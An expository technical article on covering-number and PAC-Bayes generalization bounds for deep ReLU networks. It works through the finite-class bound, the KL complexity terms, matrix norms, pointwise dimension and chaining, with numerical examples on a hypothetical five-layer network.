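# Covering-number and PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks: how they scale with depth, width and weight norm

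## Background: generalization gaps, covering numbers and PAC-Bayes bounds

A neural network learns from a finite set of examples but must also work on new inputs. A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, the trained network does at most a certain amount worse on new data than on its training data. We can compute this amount from the training set and the network alone, using quantities such as the number of examples, the number of weights or the size of the weight matrices.

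Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed the classical theory of generalization around 1970. Its bounds give no useful guarantee when a network has many more weights than training examples. Deep networks are often that large, yet they usually do well on new data. Two kinds of bound dominate attempts to explain this. Covering-number bounds depend on how many essentially different networks there are, while PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far training moves a probability distribution over weights from a reference distribution fixed beforehand.

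### Networks, errors and margins

A feedforward ReLU network takes an input vector $x$ of length at most $B$ and passes it through $L$ layers. Each layer multiplies by a weight matrix $W_l$, and every layer but the last then replaces negative entries by zero (this is the ReLU function, $\phi(t)=\max(t,0)$):

$$f_w(x) = W_L\,\phi(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))).$$

Here $w$ denotes all $p$ weights. The width $h$ is the number of units in a layer, so a weight matrix between two hidden layers has $h^2$ entries. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

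The training error $\hat R(w)$ is the fraction of the $n$ training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error $R(w)$ is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong, which people estimate in practice on held-out data. The generalization gap is $R(w)-\hat R(w)$. (A held-out set gives the test error directly, so nobody needs a bound just to learn the number. A bound is meant to identify what about the network keeps the gap small.)

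Many bounds for deep networks use a stricter count of training mistakes. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives "cat" 3.0 and "dog" 2.4 on a picture of a cat, the margin is 0.6. The margin loss $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=1$ the cat counts as a mistake although the prediction is right. Margin bounds have the form

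$$R(w)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(w)+\text{(a term that shrinks as } n \text{ and } \gamma \text{ grow)}.$$

An error rate never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1 or more holds for every network and is called vacuous. Many published bounds for deep networks are vacuous, though they are correct and informative about scaling with depth, width and weight norm.

### Why a bound on all networks at once cannot help

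The oldest strategy, called uniform convergence, is to prove that with high probability every network of a given architecture has a small gap, whichever one training picks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran an experiment that rules out the simplest version of this strategy. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) with a random one and trained standard networks with the training settings unchanged. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels, again without explicit regularization, the same architecture also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on test images.

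Suppose a bound depends only on the architecture and on $n$, and holds for every data distribution. One such distribution is real images with random labels, on which some network has a gap of 0.90, so the bound must be at least about 0.90. But the bound is the same for the network trained on true labels, whose gap is 0.14.

Letting the bound depend on the images does not help. Rademacher complexity, a standard data-dependent measure, is the average over random $\pm1$ labels of how well the best network in the class can match them. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be about 1 here, its trivial maximum. The classical measure of the size of a class of classifiers is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, so bounds based on it drop below 1 only once there are about as many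 examples as weights.

The remaining option is to let the bound depend on the particular network that training found, through its norms, its margins or its distance from a reference point. Such a bound can be large for a network that memorized random labels and small for one trained on the true labels. This approach also has limits, since *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) gives examples of linear classifiers and networks, trained by gradient descent, that generalize well although any two-sided uniform convergence bound for them is provably close to vacuous.

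### The finite-class bound

Both kinds of bound grow out of one short calculation. Start with a single network, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones with mean $R(w)$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

$$\Pr\big[R(w)-\hat R(w)>t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Training, however, chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every network that training might have chosen. Let there be $M$ candidates. The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any candidate has a gap above $t$ is at most $Me^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

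$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the $\ln M$ term to having to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best. The term is logarithmic because the probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially in $n$, so multiplying the number of candidates only adds to the exponent. With $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the gap is 0.0062 for one fixed network and 0.0124 for a million candidates. It becomes vacuous only when $\ln M$ reaches about $2n=120{,}000$, or roughly $10^{52{,}000}$ networks.

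*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a tighter bound for the case where the chosen network makes no training mistakes. A network with test error above $t$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-t)^n\le e^{-tn}$. The union bound then gives $R(w)\le(\ln M+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, without the square root. For the million candidates, the bound is 0.0003 instead of 0.0124. Deep networks often reach zero training error, so the difference matters in practice.

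### Covers, covering numbers and metric entropy

Weights are real numbers, so an architecture contains infinitely many networks and $\ln M$ is infinite. But if the scores of two networks differ by at most $\gamma/2$ on every input, their margins differ by at most $\gamma$. A finite list of networks can therefore stand in for all of them if every network is close to one on the list.

An $\varepsilon$-cover of a set is a collection of points such that every element of the set is within distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest possible size of an $\varepsilon$-cover, and it depends on the choice of distance. The metric entropy is $\ln N(\varepsilon)$.

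Take the line segment from $-1$ to $1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Each ball is an interval of length 0.2, and ten of them laid end to end cover the segment. A square with the same side needs a ten-by-ten grid, 100 balls, and a cube needs 1,000. (The balls are little squares and cubes here, because the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Round balls change the constants only.) Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the general count for a box $[-a,a]^p$:

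$$N(\varepsilon)\le\lceil a/\varepsilon\rceil^{\,p},\qquad \ln N(\varepsilon)\le p\,\ln\lceil a/\varepsilon\rceil .$$

The dimension $p$ multiplies the whole expression, while the precision appears inside a logarithm. Making the cover ten times finer adds about 2.3 to each weight's contribution, and removing a weight eliminates its contribution entirely.

Petersen and Zech derive a generalization bound from a cover by applying the finite-class bound to the centres of the balls, then adding a term for the distance between a network and its nearest centre. If the loss changes by at most $C$ times the change in the network's output, this term is $2C\varepsilon$, with $C\varepsilon$ for the training loss and $C\varepsilon$ for the test loss. Reducing $\varepsilon$ shrinks this term but increases $\ln N(\varepsilon)$.

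### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The union bound can split the failure probability $\delta$ unequally among the candidates. Before seeing the data, we fix positive numbers $P(w)$ that sum to 1 over the candidates, and allow candidate $w$ a failure probability of $\delta P(w)$. The same calculation then gives a bound with $\ln(1/P(w))$ in place of $\ln M$. This term is small for networks that looked plausible in advance and large for the rest. With continuous weights, a single network usually has probability zero, which makes the term infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving a guarantee for a distribution over networks.

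The prior $P$ is a distribution over weights that someone chooses before seeing the training data. The posterior $Q$ is a distribution over weights that may depend on the data in any way, and often consists of the trained weights plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The resulting randomized predictor draws fresh weights from $Q$ each time it makes a prediction. Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for its average test and training error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in nats, how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

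$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

with probability densities in the fraction when the weights are continuous. If $Q$ is just $P$ restricted to a region of prior mass $m$, the divergence is $\ln(1/m)$, and so a prior can do the work of a cover. The theorem in the form due to McAllester then reads: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, for all posteriors $Q$ at once,

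$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Constants vary between authors. McAllester's bound in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) has $\ln(2n/\delta)$ over $2n-1$, which makes almost no difference. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) starts from a version about four times as large, which doesn't affect the scaling but loosens the numerical values.

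The proof is short, up to a small logarithmic term. Let $\Delta(w)=R(w)-\hat R(w)$.

1. For fixed $w$ and any $\lambda>0$, Hoeffding's inequality in its exponential form says that $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$, averaged over training sets, is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$.
2. Average this over $w\sim P$. Since $P$ does not depend on the data, the two averages can trade places. Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$) then gives $\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}\le e^{\lambda^2/8n}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
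3. For every $Q$, a general inequality (the Donsker–Varadhan formula) states that $\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\lambda\Delta(w)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$.

Together these give an average gap of at most $(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/\lambda+\lambda/8n$. Minimizing over $\lambda$ produces the square root. But the best $\lambda$ depends on $Q$, and $\lambda$ must be fixed in advance, so a complete proof gives a slightly larger bound. In McAllester's form above, the $2\sqrt n$ inside the logarithm accounts for this increase.

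There is a sharper version, which Alquier credits to Langford and Seeger, with an improved constant from Maurer. It uses the KL divergence between two coin flips, with probabilities $q$ and $r$ of an error:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|r)=q\ln\frac qr+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Let $c$ be the right-hand side. The bound on the test error is the largest $r$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|r)\le c$, which is found numerically. McAllester's form follows from Pinsker's inequality, $2(q-r)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(q\|r)$, and Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that this step is loose when the training error is near zero. At zero training error, the binary form gives $1-e^{-c}$, which is roughly $c$ when $c$ is small, and McAllester's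 gives $\sqrt{c/2}$. With a divergence of 1,200 nats, $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the test error is at most 2.0% by the binary form and 10.0% by McAllester's. The binary form also stays below 1 at zero training error, however large the divergence. At 600,000 nats it gives 0.99995, which is technically nonvacuous but no more useful than a bound of 1.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics and can mislead. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm need not use, and the posterior as unrestricted, so it need not follow from Bayes' rule. The prior does not have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and the bound remains valid under a poor prior, although it becomes large.

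The prior $P$ must be independent of the training data. Suppose we train the Inception network on random labels, put all of $Q$ on the resulting weights, and set $P=Q$. The divergence is then zero, so the formula bounds the gap by about 0.01, but the actual gap is 0.90. The bound fails because step 2 of the proof swaps the average over $P$ with the average over training sets, which is valid only if $P$ is the same for every training set.

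### Matrix norms and stable rank

Bounds that look past the number of weights measure the size of each weight matrix, and they use several measures. All of them are easy to read off

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, which is also its largest singular value. Here it is 4. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, $\sqrt{16+9}=5$. The (2,1) norm $\|A\|_{2,1}$ adds up the Euclidean lengths of the columns, $4+3=7$. (Bounds for networks usually apply it to the transposed weight matrix, so that it adds the lengths of the rows, one row for each unit.)

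The stable rank of $A$ is $\|A\|_F^2/\|A\|_2^2=25/16\approx1.56$. It never exceeds the ordinary rank, which is 2 here, and singular values much smaller than the largest add little to it. Changing the 3 to 0.1 leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the stable rank to 1.0006.

### The example network

We can compare the bounds numerically on a hypothetical network with five 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices and no other parameters. Its training set is the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

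| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers, $L$ | 5 |
| Width, $h$ | 1,000 |
| Weights, $p$ | 5,000,000 |
| Training examples, $n$ | 60,000 |
| Stable rank of every $W_l$ | 10 |
| $\big(\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\big)\,B/\gamma$ | 10 |

In the last row, $B\prod_l\|W_l\|_2$ bounds the length of the output, because the ReLU function never lengthens a vector, and dividing by $\gamma$ compares that bound with the margin. The ratio is useful because it stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by ten, which multiplies both the output and the margins by ten and changes no prediction. It must also be at least $1/2$, since below that no example could have a margin above $\gamma$ and the margin loss would be 1, as Neyshabur and colleagues observe in their proof. A value of 10 is twenty times this minimum.

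If each weight matrix has a stable rank of 10, out of a possible 1,000, its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times its spectral norm. The (2,1) norm also depends on how evenly the weights are spread over the units. If all rows of $W_l$ have the same Euclidean norm, the (2,1) norm of $W_l^\top$ is $\sqrt{1{,}000\times10}=100$ times the spectral norm, the largest ratio possible at this stable rank.

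## Covering a ball of weights, and the PAC-Bayes bound that matches it

Each weight matrix of the example network has a million entries, so it is a point in a million-dimensional space. Its Frobenius norm is its distance from the origin, and the matrices with Frobenius norm at most $R$ form a ball. Counting how many small balls cover this one gives a generalization bound, and a PAC-Bayes bound with a suitable prior has almost exactly the same complexity term.

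### The volume argument

The weight vectors $w$ with $p$ entries and length at most $R$ form a ball. We pick points from this ball one at a time, each more than $\varepsilon$ away from every earlier one, until we can add no more. Every point of the ball is then within $\varepsilon$ of a picked point, because otherwise we could still add it. The picked points therefore form an $\varepsilon$-cover, and we still need to bound their number $M$.

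Put a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around each picked point. These balls do not overlap, since their centres are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and they all lie inside a ball of radius $R+\varepsilon/2$. The volume of a ball in $p$ dimensions is a constant times the $p$-th power of its radius, so

$$M\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^p\le\Big(R+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^p,\qquad N(\varepsilon)\le M\le\Big(1+\frac{2R}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p.$$

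Volume also gives a lower limit. Balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cannot cover the large ball unless their total volume is at least as large, so $N(\varepsilon)\ge(R/\varepsilon)^p$. Together,

$$p\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\ln N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;p\ln\Big(1+\frac{2R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

For $\varepsilon\le R$ the two sides differ by at most $\ln 3\approx1.1$ per weight. At $R=30$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$ they are 4.6 and 5.3 per weight, so the logarithm of the number of balls grows in proportion to $p$ however the balls are arranged.

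The exponent is the dimension of the set, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea to bound the covering number of Ahlfors regular sets, on which the mass of a small ball of radius $r$ grows like $r^k$. For a smooth curve, $k$ is 1 whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. If trained networks lay on a low-dimensional set that we could describe before seeing the data, the cover would be smaller.

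### The same cost from a prior

Now take the prior $P$ to be uniform on the ball of radius $R$ and the posterior $Q$ to be uniform on a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the trained weights, and suppose that the small ball fits inside the large one. Throughout the small ball, the density of $Q$ is $(R/\varepsilon)^p$ times that of $P$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so

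$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=p\ln\frac R\varepsilon .$$

This equals the lower bound on the metric entropy. If the trained weights are so close to the boundary that the small ball extends past it, a prior ball of radius $R+\varepsilon$ contains the small ball, and the KL term becomes $p\ln(1+R/\varepsilon)$.

In practice people use Gaussian distributions, which have no boundary. Let $Q$ be the trained weights plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight, and let $P$ be Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ around zero. The divergence is

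$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left[\frac{p\sigma^2+\|w\|^2}{\tau^2}-p+p\ln\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

With $\tau=\sigma$, the terms in $p$ cancel and leave

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

We can do better by choosing $\tau$ well. Setting the derivative in $\tau^2$ to zero gives $\tau^2=\sigma^2+\|w\|^2/p$, and substituting this value gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac p2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{p\sigma^2}\Big).$$

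Strictly, we can't choose $\tau$ this way, because the best value depends on $\|w\|$ and so on the training data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes, solves this with a union bound. Its proof fixes a list of values for $\tau^2$ in advance, each smaller than the one before by a factor of $e^{1/p}$, and gives the $j$-th value a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so the bound holds for all the values at once and we can pick the best one after training. Rounding to a value on the list adds half a nat, and the union bound adds at most $2\ln(6n+3p)$. For a million weights and 60,000 examples, the total is about 31 nats, which is negligible next to the divergence.

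### The norm form and the dimension form

The formula $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ does not contain $p$, so it can look as though the bound has escaped the number of weights. But $\ln(1+x)\le x$ for every $x\ge0$, and with $x=\|w\|^2/(p\sigma^2)$ this gives

$$\frac p2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{p\sigma^2}\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The norm form is therefore never smaller than the dimension form, and how much larger it is depends on $x$. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $p$ weights has a total length close to $\sigma\sqrt p$, so $x=\big(\|w\|/\sigma\sqrt p\big)^2$ is the squared ratio of the length of $w$ to the length of the noise. This estimate of the noise length is very accurate in high dimensions. For a million noise terms with $\sigma=0.1$, the estimate is 100, and by the tail bound in the sharpness paper the length is at most 100.4 with probability above 0.99. The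 norm form is tight only when the noise is longer than $w$. When the noise is much shorter than $w$, the dimension form is close to $p\ln\big(\|w\|/\sigma\sqrt p\big)$, which is the uniform formula with $R=\|w\|$ and $\varepsilon=\sigma\sqrt p$.

One layer of the example network has a million weights. If its Frobenius norm is 30, its root-mean-square weight is 0.03. The last column applies McAllester's bound to the dimension form with $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$.

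| Noise per weight, $\sigma$ | Total noise, $\sigma\sqrt p$ | Dimension form (nats) | Norm form (nats) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.3 | 4,605,000 | 5,000,000,000 | 6.2 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 347,000 | 500,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 43,000 | 45,000 | 0.60 |

With a total noise of 0.3, which is one percent of the norm, the bound is vacuous by a factor of six, and the norm form would give about 200. With noise of 0.1 on every weight, the two forms nearly agree and the bound drops to 0.6. If the noisy layer still made no training mistakes, the binary form of the PAC-Bayes bound would give a test error of at most 0.51.

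Noise of 0.1 is more than three times the typical weight, though. The bound on the gap falls below 1 only when $\|w\|^2$ is less than $e^{4n/p}-1$ times the squared total noise, a condition that also appears in the proof of the sharpness paper. Here that means a total noise of at least 58, or 0.058 per weight. So the norm form is accurate, and the bound useful, only if the network keeps working when noise swamps its weights one by one. (Independent noise partly cancels when a layer adds up many inputs, so this is less absurd than it sounds. How much noise a deep network tolerates depends on how its layers pass the disturbance on.)

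### Pointwise dimension

The uniform and Gaussian calculations both reduce to one quantity, the share of the prior that lies near the trained network. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, build a theory on it. Let $m_\varepsilon(w)$ be the prior mass of all networks within distance $\varepsilon$ of $w$. They define the pointwise dimension of $w$ at scale $\varepsilon$ as

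$$\ln\frac1{m_\varepsilon(w)} .$$

A small $m_\varepsilon(w)$ means that few networks drawn from the prior behave like $w$, and so $w$ is expensive. Their one-shot bound, so called because it uses a single scale, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every network $w$ at once:

$$R(w)-\hat R(w)\le\frac54\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{m_\varepsilon(w)}+\ln\frac{K_n}{\delta}}{2n}}\right\},\qquad K_n=\lceil\log_2(4\sqrt n)\rceil+1 .$$

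At $n=60{,}000$, $K_n$ is 11. If the pointwise dimension at $\varepsilon=0.02$ is 1,200 nats, the bound is 0.15.

The proof takes the posterior to be the prior restricted to the $\varepsilon$-ball around $w$. The divergence of this posterior from the prior is $\ln(1/m_\varepsilon(w))$, and the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average gap over the ball. If we measure distance by the difference between gaps, every network in the ball has a gap within $\varepsilon$ of the gap of $w$, so the gap of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$ larger than the average. The factor $5/4$ and the constant $K_n$ come from a grid of values for the parameter $\lambda$ in the PAC-Bayes proof. Unlike the basic PAC-Bayes theorem, the result applies to a single network, with no random draws at prediction time.

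We can't compute the distance, which is the difference between two gaps, without knowing the test errors. Li and Xu replace it with a larger distance, the average difference in loss on the training set plus the average difference on new data. This is still partly unknown, but we can bound it by analysing how the network responds to changes in its weights. Using a larger distance makes the balls smaller and the bound weaker, but still valid.

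Li and Xu compare the prior restricted to a ball with the posterior that minimizes their objective, the PAC-Bayes term plus the average distance from $w$. Apart from terms common to both, the objective is at most $a+\varepsilon$ for the ball, where $a$ is the pointwise dimension divided by $\lambda$. Its minimum is at least $\min\{a,\varepsilon\}$, less a small correction of $\ln 2/\lambda$. When $a$ and $\varepsilon$ balance, the ball is optimal up to about a factor of two.

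The prior therefore has to put enough mass on good networks. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) gives the minimum prior mass on well-performing predictors that any target guarantee requires. In the simplest case, a posterior that lies entirely within a set of good networks has a divergence from the prior of at least $\ln(1/P(\text{set}))$. A McAllester bound of 0.1 on the gap at $n=60{,}000$ allows a divergence of about 1,200 nats, so the set must have a prior mass of at least $e^{-1200}$, or about $10^{-521}$. The uniform prior on the ball of radius 30 gives a ball of radius 0.3 far less mass, about $10^{-2{,}000{,}000}$.

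Alquier describes a standard assumption called the prior mass condition. With exponent $d$, it requires the networks whose test error is within $r$ of the best to have prior mass at least $(r/c)^d$, for some constant $c$ and all small $r$. Restricting the prior to these networks then gives a posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is at most $d\ln(c/r)$, so $d$ takes the place of the number of weights. If the prior is uniform and the error rises quadratically from its minimum, these networks form an ellipsoid with radii proportional to $\sqrt r$, and $d=p/2$. If the error does not change along most directions, only the remaining directions count towards $d$.

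Fractal geometry has a related notion, pointwise dimension, which is the limit of $\ln m_\varepsilon/\ln\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Li and Xu argue that this limit is the wrong quantity for generalization, since a bound needs only a finite precision, at which the complexity term may be far smaller. For example, the noise of 0.1 in the table contributes 0.043 nats per weight. But the pointwise dimension is hard to compute directly. If it is 1,200, we would have to draw about $e^{1200}$ networks from the prior to find one within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network. Useful bounds therefore have to estimate the mass from the structure of the network.

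### Covering numbers as the worst case of the best prior

A covering number describes a whole set of networks, whereas the pointwise dimension depends on the network and on the prior. To compare them, choose the prior that makes the most expensive network as cheap as possible. Li and Xu state the result as

$$\ln N(2\varepsilon)\;\le\;\inf_P\,\sup_w\,\ln\frac1{m_\varepsilon(w)}\;\le\;\ln N(\varepsilon).$$

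For the right-hand inequality, we take a smallest $\varepsilon$-cover and spread the prior evenly over its $N(\varepsilon)$ centres. Every network has a centre within $\varepsilon$, so the $\varepsilon$-ball around it has mass at least $1/N(\varepsilon)$. For the left-hand inequality, we pick points more than $2\varepsilon$ apart until no more fit. These points form a $2\varepsilon$-cover, so there are at least $N(2\varepsilon)$ of them. The $\varepsilon$-balls around them do not overlap and have total mass at most 1, so whatever the prior, at least one ball has mass at most $1/N(2\varepsilon)$.

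The middle quantity is the logarithm of the fractional covering number, which allows a cover to give its centres unequal weights. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) concludes that, for independent samples, fractional covers do not improve on ordinary ones. Whether they help in online learning, where each example may depend on earlier predictions, was still open when that paper appeared, because the packing argument fails there.

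So PAC-Bayes bounds cannot beat covering numbers on every network in a class at once. In the ball of radius 30 with a million weights, every prior leaves some weight vector with a pointwise dimension of at least $p\ln(R/2\varepsilon)$, which is 3.9 million nats at $\varepsilon=0.3$. A PAC-Bayes bound can still be much smaller for the network that training actually finds, if the prior favours its neighbourhood. (The calculation also measures distance between weights. Two distant weight vectors may compute nearly the same function, and then a ball in terms of loss is much larger.)

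Prior mass also limits what any learning algorithm can achieve. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) proves a bound of this kind, in the tradition of Fano's inequality from information theory, for learners that may choose what to observe. Given a prior on the possible truths, let $I$ be the most information, in nats, that the data can carry about which one holds. Suppose that, for every answer, the truths under which its loss is below $\Delta$ have total prior probability at most $\frac14e^{-2I}$. Then every algorithm has an expected loss of at least $\Delta/2$ under some truth. As with covering numbers, this limit is for the worst case, and a particular problem may be much easier.

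Li and Xu also prove a lower bound for their one-shot bound. For every training set and every prior, the largest absolute gap in the class is at least half the largest value of the bound's complexity term. The proof chooses $\varepsilon$ so large that every ball contains the whole class and the prior drops out. This leaves the diameter of the class, measured by the differences between gaps, which is at most twice the largest gap. The result shows that the bound loses little in the worst case, but only when the distance is defined by the gaps themselves, which are the unknown quantities we want to bound.

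### Chaining and Dudley's entropy integral

The one-shot bound and the basic covering bound both use a single $\varepsilon$, which makes them looser than necessary. They treat the $N(\varepsilon)$ centres as unrelated predictors, each with a training error that fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$. Two neighbouring centres have almost the same loss on every example, so the difference between their generalization gaps fluctuates much less. Chaining uses this by approximating a network in steps.

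The construction in *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) is typical. Take a smallest cover at each of the scales $1,\frac12,\frac14,\dots$ and let $w_k$ be the centre nearest to $w$ at scale $\varepsilon_k=2^{-k}$. We can write the loss of $w$ as the loss of the single coarsest centre, plus the differences between successive centres, plus a small remainder:

$$\ell(w)=\ell(w_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[\ell(w_k)-\ell(w_{k-1})\big]+\big[\ell(w)-\ell(w_m)\big].$$

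The $k$-th difference has size at most $\varepsilon_k+\varepsilon_{k-1}=3\varepsilon_k$. There are at most $N(\varepsilon_k)^2$ possible pairs of centres at that step. The largest of $M$ averages of $n$ terms with random signs and root-mean-square size $s$ is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$, so step $k$ contributes at most

$$3\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\frac{4\ln N(\varepsilon_k)}{n}}=6\,\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon_k)}{n}} .$$

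Coarse steps are large but have few pairs, while fine steps have many pairs but hardly matter because $\varepsilon_k$ is small. Each $\varepsilon_k$ is twice the distance to the next scale, so the sum is at most 12 times an integral. This gives Dudley's entropy integral, a bound on the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ of losses between 0 and 1:

$$\mathfrak R\;\le\;\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon\right\}.$$

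The distance here is the root-mean-square difference in loss over the training examples. To get a bound on the test error, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a result from Bartlett and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+2\,\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R$ refers to a loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$.

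The gain from chaining depends on how fast the entropy $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If $\ln N(\varepsilon)=p\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as for a ball of weights, the integral of $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ from 0 to 1 is about $0.89\sqrt p$, so the complexity is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. Using a single scale instead adds only a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln(n/p)}$.

It is larger when $\ln N(\varepsilon)=d/\varepsilon^2$. Entropies of this form arise when a limit on a norm, instead of the number of weights, controls the class. With one scale we have to minimize

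$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}}=\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt{d/n}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The two terms balance at $\varepsilon=(d/n)^{1/4}$, so the bound is $2(d/n)^{1/4}$. With many scales, the integrand is $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, and its integral down to the finest scale $\alpha$ is $\sqrt d\,\ln(1/\alpha)$. Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt{d/n}$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a logarithm. Halving this bound takes about four times as many examples, compared with sixteen times as many for the first bound.

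At $d=60$ and $n=60{,}000$, a single scale bounds the gap by about 0.42 with constants included, while Dudley's integral with the constants above gives about 2.5. Dudley's bound is smaller only once $n$ reaches roughly 60 million times $d$. A sharper proof could reduce the constants, but chaining as usually stated improves the scaling of a bound more than its numerical value at realistic sample sizes.

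### Chaining with a prior

Dudley's integral uses the covering number at every scale, so it charges each network for the hardest part of the class at each scale separately, although no single network need be hard at all of them. Generic chaining, which Fernique began and Talagrand completed, integrates first and takes the worst network afterwards:

$$\inf_P\,\sup_w\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln\frac1{m_\varepsilon(w)}}\;d\varepsilon .$$

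This expression is correct up to constant factors for the largest value of a Gaussian process (a family of random variables whose every finite linear combination is Gaussian). *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) contrasts this with Dudley's bound. The integrand is the square root of the pointwise dimension, so generic chaining already contains a prior.

Audibert and Bousquet combined chaining with PAC-Bayes bounds in the 2000s. Their bound, as Audibert summarizes it in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, stays finite when the posterior concentrates on a single predictor, while the usual divergence from a continuous prior becomes infinite. Chaining avoids this by comparing one centre with a prior over finitely many centres at each scale, and multiplying the resulting divergence by that scale. *PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (2019) describes chaining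 as a sophisticated way of applying union bounds. It also notes that the Audibert–Bousquet chain must start from one fixed predictor, and that their result does not connect ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds for randomized predictors to bounds for single predictors.

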